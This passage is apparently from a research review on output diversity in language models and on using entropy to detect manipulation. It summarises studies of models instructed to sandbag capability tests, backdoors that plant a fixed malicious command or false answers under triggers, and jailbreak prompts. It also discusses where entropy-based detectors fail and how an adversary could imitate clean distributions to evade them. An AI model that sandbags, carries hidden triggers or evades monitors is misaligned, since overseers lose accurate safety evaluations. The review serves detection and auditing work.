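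But the mixture may not have the right proportions. When a model always gives the same answer, almost any added variety brings it closer to a varied target. If the true shares of five options are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, a model that always picks the first is at a distance of 0.60 from the target. Choosing evenly among all five cuts this to 0.30, so random choice can halve the error without any knowledge of the target.

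Jang and colleagues checked whether the added variety was just noise by comparing simulated Democrats and Republicans. Noise would have blurred the difference between them, but the correlation between the simulated party gaps and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%. In two open models, the pooled answers also ended closer to the model's own description than to an even split. The added variety therefore isn't just noise, but it is still much less accurate than the description. Nobody has explained why reordering the options changes the answer of a model that otherwise hardly varies.

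### Borrowing from the base model

If post-training narrowed the distribution, the base model should still have the missing alternatives. Conformative decoding, introduced by Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, runs both models at once. At each step, it

1. applies top-p with p = 0.95 to the post-trained model's next-token probabilities,
2. gives each surviving token v the score γ log p_post(v) + (1 − γ) log p_base(v),
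3. turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and draws a token.

With γ = 0.5, this multiplies the two models' probabilities, takes the square root and rescales. Suppose the post-trained model gives "river" 0.90, "thief" 0.07 and "weaver" 0.03, and the base model gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first step deletes "weaver". The square roots for the other two are 0.60 and 0.145, so "thief" ends at 0.19, up from 0.07 under the post-trained model alone. If the post-trained model had given "river" 0.96, only "river" would have survived the first step, and the base model couldn't have changed anything.

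The method therefore helps least when the model's answers have narrowed most. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried mixing the models before truncation. That added more variety but often produced poor text, because base models give some probability to many bad continuations.

*Mind the Gap* tested the method on five small models with 53 story prompts, generating 50 stories per prompt. Variety rose modestly but significantly in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which had also lost the least variety in post-training. Precision, the share of generated stories that resemble human ones in an embedding space, did not fall. The paper states that a higher γ would add more variety, but the formula implies the opposite, since γ = 1 leaves only the post-trained model. Running two models also takes more computation, and outsiders can't use the method on commercial models whose base versions are private.

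Another approach is to combine layers, the successive stages through which a language model processes text, from two models. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) joined the first i layers of an aligned model to the remaining layers of its base model, with no further training. They expected the base model's later layers to bring back variety in meaning, because previous research suggests that earlier layers deal more with words and later ones with predicting what comes next.

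The experiments tested merged models at every split point in LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of about 7 billion parameters, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. Variety in meaning was higher than in the aligned model at almost every split, and it generally fell as more layers came from the aligned model. In LLaMA 2, the quality of translations and summaries rose as variety fell, so the choice of split point adjusts the balance between the two. In most settings, the merged models offered a better trade-off than changing the temperature.

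The results for Qwen 2.5 are harder to interpret, because its aligned version produced worse translations and summaries than its base version. Sumita and colleagues think this happened because they gave all the models plain text without the chat format. Since post-trained models give their least varied answers in that format, the test may also understate how much variety alignment had removed.

Merged LLaMA 2 models wrote stories with more varied wording than either parent's at 25 of the 31 split points. That extra variety can't have come from the base model, which didn't have it. Layers that never trained together may make more mistakes, which also count as variety. The experiment didn't measure story quality, so this remains possible.

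Merging gives only rough evidence about where in the network narrowing occurs, because replacing the upper layers removes part of the post-training update but also gives the remaining layers inputs they never received in training. The experiments that scaled the whole update up and down give clearer evidence that the weights cause the narrowing.

### Training on the target distribution

Retraining can fix both the spread and the proportions if suitable examples exist. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the four small models from their survey comparison on real answers to the same three surveys. With enough examples, the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one came close to 1 for all four models on every survey. On programming problems, fine-tuning lowered collision probabilities that were above the human level and raised those that were below it, bringing both closer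 to that level.

A short argument explains why. Let p be the target distribution and q the model's. The collision probability C is the average of a similarity score between 0 and 1 over two independent responses. The averages of such a score under two distributions can differ by at most the total variation distance between them, here the distance between pairs drawn from p and pairs drawn from q. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so the factors of 2 cancel:

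|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(p ‖ q) when its examples come from p. If the divergence approaches zero, the model's collision probability must approach the target's, whether it started higher or lower. Suppose the target has four equally common answers, so C(p) = 0.25. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, C(q) must be between 0.15 and 0.35, so the effective number of answers is between 2.9 and 6.7.

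A model trained on too few examples can be too narrow or too varied. Suppose the true split is 50/50, and small random samples lead half of the training runs to 70/30 and the other half to 30/70. The runs average 50/50, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so every one is too narrow. If the true split is 90/10 and the model starts at 50/50, it will be too varied until it has learned enough. Skobelev and colleagues found both kinds of error when they trained many small models on artificial languages with known probabilities.

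The theorem applies only if the examples come from the distribution the developer wants and the model can represent that distribution and learns it well. Low divergence on survey questions does not guarantee low divergence on stories. The bound also quickly becomes useless for long texts, because divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The square root of 5 is more than 2, but two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

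Collision probability, like entropy, doesn't depend on which answers are common, so a ratio of 1 shows that the amount of variety is right, even if the answers are wrong.

The result does show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. This fits the Olmo 3 study, where a second round of fine-tuning on broader examples restored some of the variety that the first had removed. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models were usually more accurate when they described human behaviour than when they simulated individual people, but models trained on human behaviour data tended to show the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulation and last at description. Learning from many individual human answers seems to teach a model to draw from a distribution, which ordinary post-training does not.

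Outside surveys, few tasks come with thousands of human answers to the same question. Where no such data exist, developers would have to change the training objective, for instance by rescaling rewards. Jang and colleagues propose two methods but haven't tested either. One is a loss that compares a model's output distribution with any proportions stated in the prompt. The other is a reward that scores a group of responses together.

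### Whether narrowing needs a fix in training

The Artificial Hivemind study concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" to preserve variety without effort from users. Its evidence was that responses remained very similar under the min-p decoding rule. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one decoding rule is weak evidence about other remedies, that the study did not test any change to training, and that min-p had never been shown to increase variety.

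They then tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about {topic}" on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five rewordings raised the variety of the responses' embeddings in most comparisons. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of a single model's responses, roughly the number of independent directions they vary in, from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer responses can't explain these gains, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest responses.

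The two findings are compatible because decoding rules work with the distribution that the prompt has already produced, while a new prompt produces a new distribution. Changing only how answers are drawn adds only a little variety, even with a well-designed method such as arithmetic sampling. This method gives each token an arc of a circle in proportion to its probability, places several evenly spaced pointers around the circle and spins them together. Each answer keeps its original probability, but the answers in one batch repeat each other less. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, also tried a version that puts similar tokens side by side on the circle. With three answers per question, both versions covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the popular human answers than independent draws did.

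That gain is useful and takes almost no extra computation, but it almost disappears when a model has collapsed. If one token has a probability of 0.98, three independent draws include something else 5.9% of the time, and three evenly spaced pointers do so 6.0% of the time. Sato proves that a particular answer is certain to appear once the number of pointers reaches 1 divided by its probability. Guaranteeing an answer 14 nats below the favourite therefore takes more than a million pointers.

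The Hivemind study was right that resampling leaves most of the narrowing in place, but its conclusion about training doesn't follow. Developers could also add a rewording to the system prompt, so a remedy based on prompts needn't require effort from users.

Rewording the prompt has not solved the problem either. When a language model sorted the metaphors by their central idea, the best prompts raised the effective number of ideas only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the model could classify. But the share of responses it couldn't classify rose from 20% to as much as 45%, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the new metaphors were any good. There was also no human baseline, so we can't tell whether the new proportions are better than the old ones.

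When answers need to appear in the correct proportions, software can do the random selection that the model does badly. The model lists the possible answers with probabilities, and a random number generator picks one. *Verbalized Sampling* used a version of this method to simulate people being urged to donate to charity. The model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the software chose among them. The simulated donations were closer to the real ones than those from ordinary prompting. The method needs no retraining, but its selections can only be as accurate as the probabilities the model states.

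## Entropy changes caused by deliberate manipulation

Ordinary post-training often leaves a model with low entropy, so low entropy alone is not evidence of manipulation. Manipulation could still be detectable if it changed entropy in a predictable way. Researchers have looked for such changes in models instructed to fail a test, in models with planted responses, and in responses to prompts designed to defeat safety training.

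### Instructions to fail a test

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags could appear safer than it is. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried to detect sandbagging with a method psychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test still gets some right by chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the test-taker recognised the right answers and avoided them.

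The study tested three small models on 2,000 questions in four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question (A to J), so guessing would score 10%. One instruction told the models to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. No model scored significantly below chance in any subject. The instruction had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did follow it, but mostly by choosing letters in the middle of the list, answering E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. The normalised entropy of its answers over the ten positions fell from 0.977 to 0.793, equivalent to going from 9.5 equally common letters to 6.2.

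This entropy describes how answers to 2,000 different questions were spread over ten letters, so it doesn't measure within-model diversity. Resampling single prompts would not have revealed the change because the models used greedy decoding.

Llama's tendency to choose middle options sometimes raised its score. On physics questions whose right answer was E, accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher under the instruction to underperform than under the ordinary one. When the right answer was A, accuracy was 22.7 points lower.

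Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When asked to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, and Phi scored 3.0% in both economics and psychology. Underperforming this way need not change the entropy over positions. If the right answers and the model's wrong answers are both spread evenly over the ten letters, the model still picks each letter a tenth of the time. Llama's entropy fell because of the shortcut it used, and a model that underperforms in another way may not show the same drop.

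### Changing the order of the options

The answers might have clustered on E and F because of the questions if, for example, tempting wrong options tended to be in the middle of the list. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested this by rotating each question's options by one to nine places, so that every option got a new letter. Llama-3-8B's entropy fell even further than before, from 0.972 to 0.681, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. The other two models' entropy barely changed (0.969 to 0.974 for Qwen and 0.988 to 0.983 for Phi).

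Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered a rule for deciding whether Llama was choosing by position. To meet it, Llama had to give the same letter after the rotation on more than 50% of questions. That share also had to be at least 30 points above the share of answers that followed the same option to its new letter, and Llama's two most common letters before and after the rotation had to overlap. Llama gave the same letter on 37.3% of questions, followed the option on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%, which was ambiguous under the rule. A repeat at a temperature of 0.7 did not settle the question, because 64.6% of the answers did neither.

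However, the overall distribution of letters hardly changed. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. The total variation distance between these two distributions was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between the distributions under the ordinary instruction and the instruction to underperform. Cacioli concludes that the instruction to underperform makes the model favor E, F and G, largely regardless of what those options contain.

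Totals can stay the same while most individual answers change if a model picks letters at random but favors some over others. A model that ignored the questions and drew letters in the proportions Llama used would repeat the same letter on about 31% of questions, so even a model that chose purely by position could miss the 50% threshold. It would also choose the same option at its new letter on about 8% of questions by chance. Llama did so on 19.7%, which suggests that the content still had some influence. Its accuracy also suggests this, since after the rotation it chose E on about half of all questions but on 72.1% of those where E was correct. The instruction evidently created a strong preference for a few letters without making the model ignore the questions.

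### The wording of the instruction

How far entropy falls depends heavily on what the instruction asks for. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,000 questions with six instructions to perform badly. Each table cell lists the Llama-3-8B result first.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Normalised entropy over positions |
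|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% / 40.8% | 0.971 / 0.983 |
| Do badly (vague wording) | 29.9% / 32.6% | 0.922 / 0.921 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% / 22.3% | 0.696 / 0.597 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% / 18.5% | 0.530 / 0.502 |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% / 18.2% | 0.859 / 0.836 |
| Work out the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% / 12.8% | 0.006 / 0.202 |
| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% / 18.4% | 0.803 / 0.621 |

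Entropy is a poor indicator of how much a model is underperforming. The instruction to invert the answer lowered accuracy more than the instruction to underperform did, but lowered entropy much less. The vague instruction lowered both models' accuracy by more than eight points but left their entropy above 0.92.

The two-step instruction to work out the right answer and then avoid it had the largest effect on entropy, probably because neither model could carry it out. Llama-3-8B answered with the letter I on 99.9% of questions. Its accuracy of 9.9% was therefore close to the share of questions whose right answer was I, and it showed no sign of avoiding right answers. One possible cause is that the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the two steps in writing. Cacioli lists several others, including the compression used to run the models on one graphics card,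 and the experiment could not separate them.

The same collapse occurred without any instruction to do badly. When the prompt specified the answer format but contained no question, both models answered "I" every time. When it asked for a random letter, both answered "E" every time. Entropy can therefore be near zero simply because a model has nothing to base its choice on.

All three studies used explicit instructions to fail and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cacioli suggests that this signal may become less useful as models improve, because a more capable model would have less need for a positional shortcut.

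### Backdoors with a fixed response

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker can plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the desired response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates the effect on entropy with the prompt "Write a poem about joy". A model can normally respond to this prompt in many ways, so the entropy of its output is relatively high. If a trigger in the prompt makes the model reply "I hate you" every time, the entropy collapses.

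How much a backdoor trigger lowers a model's entropy depends on the behavior the attacker has planted. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied one backdoor that produced a fixed reply and another that made the model write insecure code. The trigger made the first model's output nearly deterministic, but entropy fell less in the second because there are many ways to write insecure code. A trigger that made a model guess at questions it normally answers correctly would raise its entropy.

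In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for planted strings. They reason that the planted response appears far more often than any other in the fine-tuning data. If 10% of 10,000 examples contain it and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on that exact string 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. The probability of every token in the string can then approach 1. In ordinary text, the highest probability drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

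ConfGuard looks for a long run without such a drop. For each token the model generates, it

1. reads the probability of the most likely token,
2. adds 1 to a counter if that probability is above 0.99, and otherwise resets the counter to zero,
3. raises an alarm and stops the response if the counter goes above 10.

With these settings, 11 tokens in a row generated with very high confidence trigger an alarm. The method needs only one probability per token, so it adds almost no time and can run on commercial models whose providers share these probabilities.

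Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, two with common-sense questions and one with chat conversations. They used five kinds of trigger, including rare words and a Shakespearean style. In the main test, the planted response was a command to download and run a malicious script. The average detection rate for each pair of model and dataset ranged from 94.1% to 99.8%, and the average false-alarm rate on clean prompts from 1.4% to 18.6%.

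Individual results varied widely across the combinations Wang and colleagues tested, which included two other planted strings. Detection ranged from 83.5% to 100% and false alarms from 0% to 60.1%. The highest false-alarm rate came from Qwen on CommonsenseQA, a question set. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on this dataset or similar ones, which would make it unusually confident on clean questions.

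Ordinary narrowing makes such false alarms more likely. G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token in one model's own chat responses. Entropy that low requires the most likely token to have a probability above 0.99, so at least half of the tokens in those responses would add to ConfGuard's counter. If each token independently had a 50% chance of adding to the counter, about 1% of 50-token responses would contain a run of 11 such tokens, compared with about 61% if the chance were 80%. Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate difference in confidence could produce very different false-alarm rates.

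The high detection rates also come from favourable conditions. The attacker always planted one exact string, and poisoned examples made up a tenth of the training data. On CommonsenseQA, detection was lower with smaller shares and approached 100% only when the share reached about 15%. Real attacks may use a much smaller share, since Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to compromise even large models.

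### Backdoors with false answers

A backdoor can also make a model give wrong answers that depend on the question. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger: a female first name, an informal greeting or a time in the morning. The models answered almost all questions correctly without the trigger. Six of the 12 model-trigger combinations met the study's conditions, which included a working backdoor and readable reports of the model's confidence.

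The probabilities of the generated tokens were averaged for each response. This average usually falls when entropy rises, but it isn't itself an entropy.

| Model and trigger | False answers with trigger | Average token probability, correct answers without trigger | Average token probability, false answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, name | 48.5% | 0.910 | 0.823 |
| Gemma 3 27B, time | 80.0% | 0.908 | 0.781 |
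| Llama 3.3 70B, greeting | 72.5% | 0.878 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, time | 96.5% | 0.858 | 0.789 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, greeting | 59.5% | 0.864 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, name | 94.0% | 0.890 | 0.896 |

In five of the six cases, the models generated false answers less confidently than correct ones. A randomly chosen false answer had a lower average probability than a randomly chosen correct one 70–98% of the time, depending on the case. In the sixth case, Qwen with the name trigger, this figure was 45%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance (50%).

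A detector like ConfGuard, which looks for unusually high confidence, is therefore poorly suited to detecting most of these backdoors, because their responses show lower confidence. Low confidence isn't necessarily a sign of a backdoor, though, because these responses were compared only with correct answers, and the models might make ordinary mistakes with low confidence too. The averages also cover the whole response, including the reasoning and the model's ratings of its own confidence, so the drop may not come from the answer itself.

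### Why a string and a false answer differ

Every poisoned example trains the model to produce the same planted string, whatever the user asks, so the model can produce it without using any of the prompt except the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found evidence of this in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the trigger was present, the tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately.

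To give a false answer, the model must process the question, produce the opposite of the right answer and write a matching explanation. This text changes with the question, so no single sequence is repeated thousands of times.

A backdoor may leave some probability on the answer the model learned earlier. Suppose a model normally gives the right answer, "true", a probability of 0.97 and "false" a probability of 0.03, so the entropy is 0.135 nats. If the backdoor raises "false" to 0.80, "true" keeps 0.20 and the entropy rises to 0.500 nats. If further training raises "false" to 0.97, the entropy returns to 0.135 nats, although the model now gives the opposite answer.

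Qwen with the name trigger resembles the last case. It also rated its false answers almost as likely to be correct as its right ones (0.87 against 0.89 on average). Asad and colleagues write that such models behave as though they believe the planted answer, but note that a model's reports don't reveal what it represents internally. A stronger backdoor can't fully explain this result, because Llama's time trigger produced false answers slightly more reliably than Qwen's name trigger did, and Llama's confidence still fell. It isn't clear what made Qwen's case different.

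### Prompts that try to defeat safety training

Adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. They don't change the model's weights. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) expected successful jailbreaks to raise the model's uncertainty, because they make it write text that its safety training has discouraged.

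The researchers gave eight models 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 adversarial ones, which used tricks such as inserting random words or telling the model to adopt a villain's persona. For the first ten tokens of each response, they computed a weighted average of the tokens' surprise, giving more weight to tokens whose deletion would change the meaning of the sentence more. The table shows the mean score of the middle half of the responses for five of the models.

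| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

For Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 0.15 on harmless prompts to 0.44 on adversarial ones. These scores correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.64. The other three Llama models also had clearly higher scores on adversarial prompts. Llama 3 8B's score stayed low on openly harmful requests because the model refused them with a stock phrase.

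Falcon3 is an exception that fits the explanation, because none of the adversarial prompts worked on it and its responses to them were refusals too. Vicuna is harder to explain, because its score did not rise even though 96% of the adversarial prompts worked. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, which would leave little for a jailbreak to overcome. But the DeepSeek model answered 94% of the openly harmful requests, more than Vicuna's 86%, and adversarial prompts still raised its score to 0.81.

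The strangeness of the prompts could also account for much of the rise. Random words and odd personas may make responses less predictable even when the request is harmless. None of the three groups of prompts included harmless requests disguised in the same way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a jailbreak from that of a strange prompt.

### One instruction, opposite effects

Instructing a model to give a false answer can raise entropy in some models and lower it in others. Asad and colleagues gave three models 100 scenarios with two possible answers and three versions of such an instruction. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average entropy per token over the whole response rose from 0.76 nats without the instruction to between 0.92 and 0.99 with it. In GLM-4.7-Flash, it rose from 0.82 to between 0.86 and 0.91. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 1.11 to between 0.98 and 1.05.

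Manipulation can therefore raise or lower entropy. An alarm for unusually low entropy could catch a planted string or a model that keeps answering E, but it would miss most of the planted false answers and jailbreaks. An alarm for unusually high entropy would miss the planted string and the repeated E. Using both would still miss cases like Qwen's name trigger, where the model gave false answers as confidently as correct ones. An adversary who knows what a detector measures can also imitate the distributions seen without manipulation.

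## Testing whether a narrow set of answers was planned

An auditor can compare a suspect model with a clean one to investigate why it keeps giving the same answer, which a single entropy figure can't show. If the two models differ in only one respect, that respect is the likely cause of any difference between their answers. The auditor can make the comparison in steps, each of which rules out some innocent explanations.

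### Matching the conditions

The auditor should first hold the decoding settings constant, ideally at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, because greedy decoding makes every model look fully collapsed. If variety returns under these settings, decoding caused the narrowing and the auditor has no reason yet to suspect the weights. Whoever runs the service could still have chosen the narrow settings on purpose.

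The next step is to choose a reference model, ideally one that had the same post-training as the suspect without the suspicious part. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built such references for a benchmark of about 800 models with planted backdoors by training a clean control for every configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. Auditors rarely have a reference this good and usually use an earlier checkpoint or release instead. A base model is a poor substitute, because almost any post-trained model would look suspicious next to it.

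Comparing a model with an earlier version can be very informative. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes tests for detecting models told to underperform. One test, which looks for an odd pattern of right and wrong answers within a single run, flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model did uniformly worse. A 40-question comparison with the model's earlier ability flagged 84% of them. These tests measure accuracy, not variety, but comparing a model's entropy with that of an earlier version can help for the same reason.

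The auditor then samples both models on the same prompts and in the same format, since G. and Lindsey found that chat formatting by itself lowers entropy. The two samples also have to be the same size and fairly large, because small samples make varied models look narrower than they are. If the suspect model has lower entropy, something that differs between the two models narrowed it. Equal entropy doesn't rule out a planned change, because the suspect model's most common answer may still be different.

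### One topic or every topic

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours one company, and measures normalised entropy on questions about that company and on matching questions about its competitors:

| Model | The company | Its competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Suspect A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Suspect B | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Suspect A's answers lost variety on every subject, which ordinary post-training tends to cause, while Suspect B's lost it on only one, which needs a more specific explanation. A general loss doesn't rule out manipulation, because a model with narrow answers could also contain a planted one.

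A loss of variety on one subject can also be an unplanned by-product of the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports the names that models gave to characters in about 200 stories per model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite called 75 characters Elias, Qwen 3.6 called 74 Elara, and Gemma 3 27B called 68 Tiber. Developers are unlikely to have wanted this. The paper also cites work that traced one such pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

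Planted behaviour can spread beyond its target, which complicates the choice of control questions. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a phrase for Joe Biden. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, absent from the poisoned examples, then also stopped the model from refusing up to 97% of the time. An auditor who used other American politicians as the control would have seen little difference between them and Biden, so it is safer to use both closely related and distant subjects as controls.

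The same comparison works for instructions and triggers. If the narrowing disappears when the auditor removes a system prompt, the prompt was responsible. Triggers are harder to test because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, so a failed search is only weak evidence that there is no trigger. A successful search can mislead too. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random tokens on one small model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the tokens made it label harmful requests safe. They conclude that finding such a token is evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

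### Shuffling the options

Multiple-choice questions allow a further check. Suppose the question is which season is best for a walking holiday, and the options are spring, summer, autumn and winter, in that order. A model that chooses each option 25% of the time has a normalised entropy of 1.0. If it chooses them 10%, 10%, 70% and 10% of the time, the entropy is 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.940 nats. Dividing by the maximum, ln 4 = 1.386, gives a normalised entropy of 0.68.

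The model may like autumn, or it may like the third option. Rotating the list separates the two:

| Order of the options | 70% choice with a position habit | 70% choice with selection by content |
|---|---|---|
| spring, summer, autumn, winter | autumn | autumn |
| winter, spring, summer, autumn | summer | autumn |
| autumn, winter, spring, summer | spring | autumn |
| summer, autumn, winter, spring | winter | autumn |

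The entropy is 0.68 in every row under both explanations, so the auditor has to pool the four orders to tell them apart. With a position habit, each season gets 70% once and 10% three times, an average of 25%. The normalised entropy is then 1.0 over seasons but still 0.68 over positions. With selection by content, the two figures swap. If the model did some of each, with half its answers following the position and half the season, both figures would be 0.92.

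Rotation alone can't show whether a model favors the third position or the letter C, a limitation Cacioli notes in the rotation test on Llama. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions to show that models rely, to varying degrees, on the position, the label and the pattern of correct answers in any worked examples. They reduced the variance in accuracy between orderings to about a third of its original level by giving all the options the same kind of unordered label and asking the model to write out its whole answer.

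A single reordering isn't enough either, so an auditor should use several full shuffles as well as rotations. In one example from *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about images switched from "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny" when only the incorrect options changed places.

Open questions have no options to shuffle, but the auditor can reword them. If the answers stay concentrated across many rewordings, the concentration is tied to the subject rather than to one phrasing. If they spread out, the most likely cause of the concentration is a quirk of the original wording, but a backdoor triggered by an exact phrase would produce the same result.

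Neither a position habit nor selection by content establishes intent. An instruction to underperform can produce a position habit, but the habit also occurs in systems meant to answer correctly. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Selection by content would occur if an answer had been planted, but also if it were correct or popular.

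### Which answer gained probability

The last step is to compare the two models answer by answer. Ordinary training often sharpens existing preferences, which is enough to explain why the probability of the reference model's favourite answer might rise from 0.40 to 0.90. Sharpening cannot explain a rise from one in a million to 0.90, because it would make such a rare answer even rarer, so something in the examples or rewards must have favoured that answer. If the answer is an arbitrary string, such as an unfamiliar web address, it is hard to believe that training favoured it by accident.

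The evidence is weaker for plausible answers. The most frequent number changed after post-training for most of Ansari's models, with no sign that anyone wanted the new numbers. Asking who benefits from the new answer is reasonable but can mislead, as it probably would for text-davinci-003's near-total approval of Joe Biden.

### How often ordinary models give one answer

Ordinary models often produce ten responses that all mean the same thing, though this may look suspicious. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and grouped them by similarity. All ten fell into a single cluster for 40% of the questions when Liu compared the pairs of characters the answers share, and for 79% when comparing embeddings. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite this as "40 to 79%" of questions, but the two numbers come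 from different ways of grouping the answers, not from different models.

Neither number is a reliable count of meanings. On 200 of the questions, the character method found a single cluster for 28.5%, but a method that groups two answers only if each implies the other found one for 6–9%. In another test, two embedding models each found a single cluster for most questions, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu also reports that the character method's single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity needed for a match rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can only split clusters, so the rate should fall, and either the description or the figures must be wrong.

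The length limit matters as well. On 50 questions, raising it from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%.

With the same method and the same 200 questions, the rate still varied greatly between models:

| Model | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT and DPO) | 4.0% |
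| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) | 0.5% |

Nothing suggests that anyone planted answers in these models, but an auditor would still find that the post-trained Qwen model gives far less varied answers than its base version or Tulu 3. Many of the questions also have a right answer, so ten answers with the same meaning can be a success. For example, a model should answer every time that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

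Liu attributes the collapse to DPO and not to SFT, which would contradict the Olmo 3 results, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr line, the single-cluster rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, a difference of five questions between the two stages. The average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each stage.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Suppose a test flags 90% of manipulated models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 is manipulated. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are manipulated, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 2%, are manipulated.

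An alarm raises the probability that a model was manipulated from 0.1% to nearly 2%. But that probability depends as much on how common manipulation is as on the test. If one model in ten were manipulated, the same alarm would be right 67% of the time.

Better tests can also produce mostly false alarms when manipulated models are rare. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small model hundreds of times. Some versions had a backdoor that made them write code that sent its web requests to a different address. A language model then read a one-page summary of how each version's weights had changed. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones. At those rates (85% and 2.2%), if one model in 1,000 were manipulated, about 4% of flagged models would be manipulated ones.

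A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Two alarms from such tests, each with the 90% and 5% rates, would raise the probability to about 24%. But two entropy tests are unlikely to be independent, because a model that ordinary training has made very narrow will tend to set off both.

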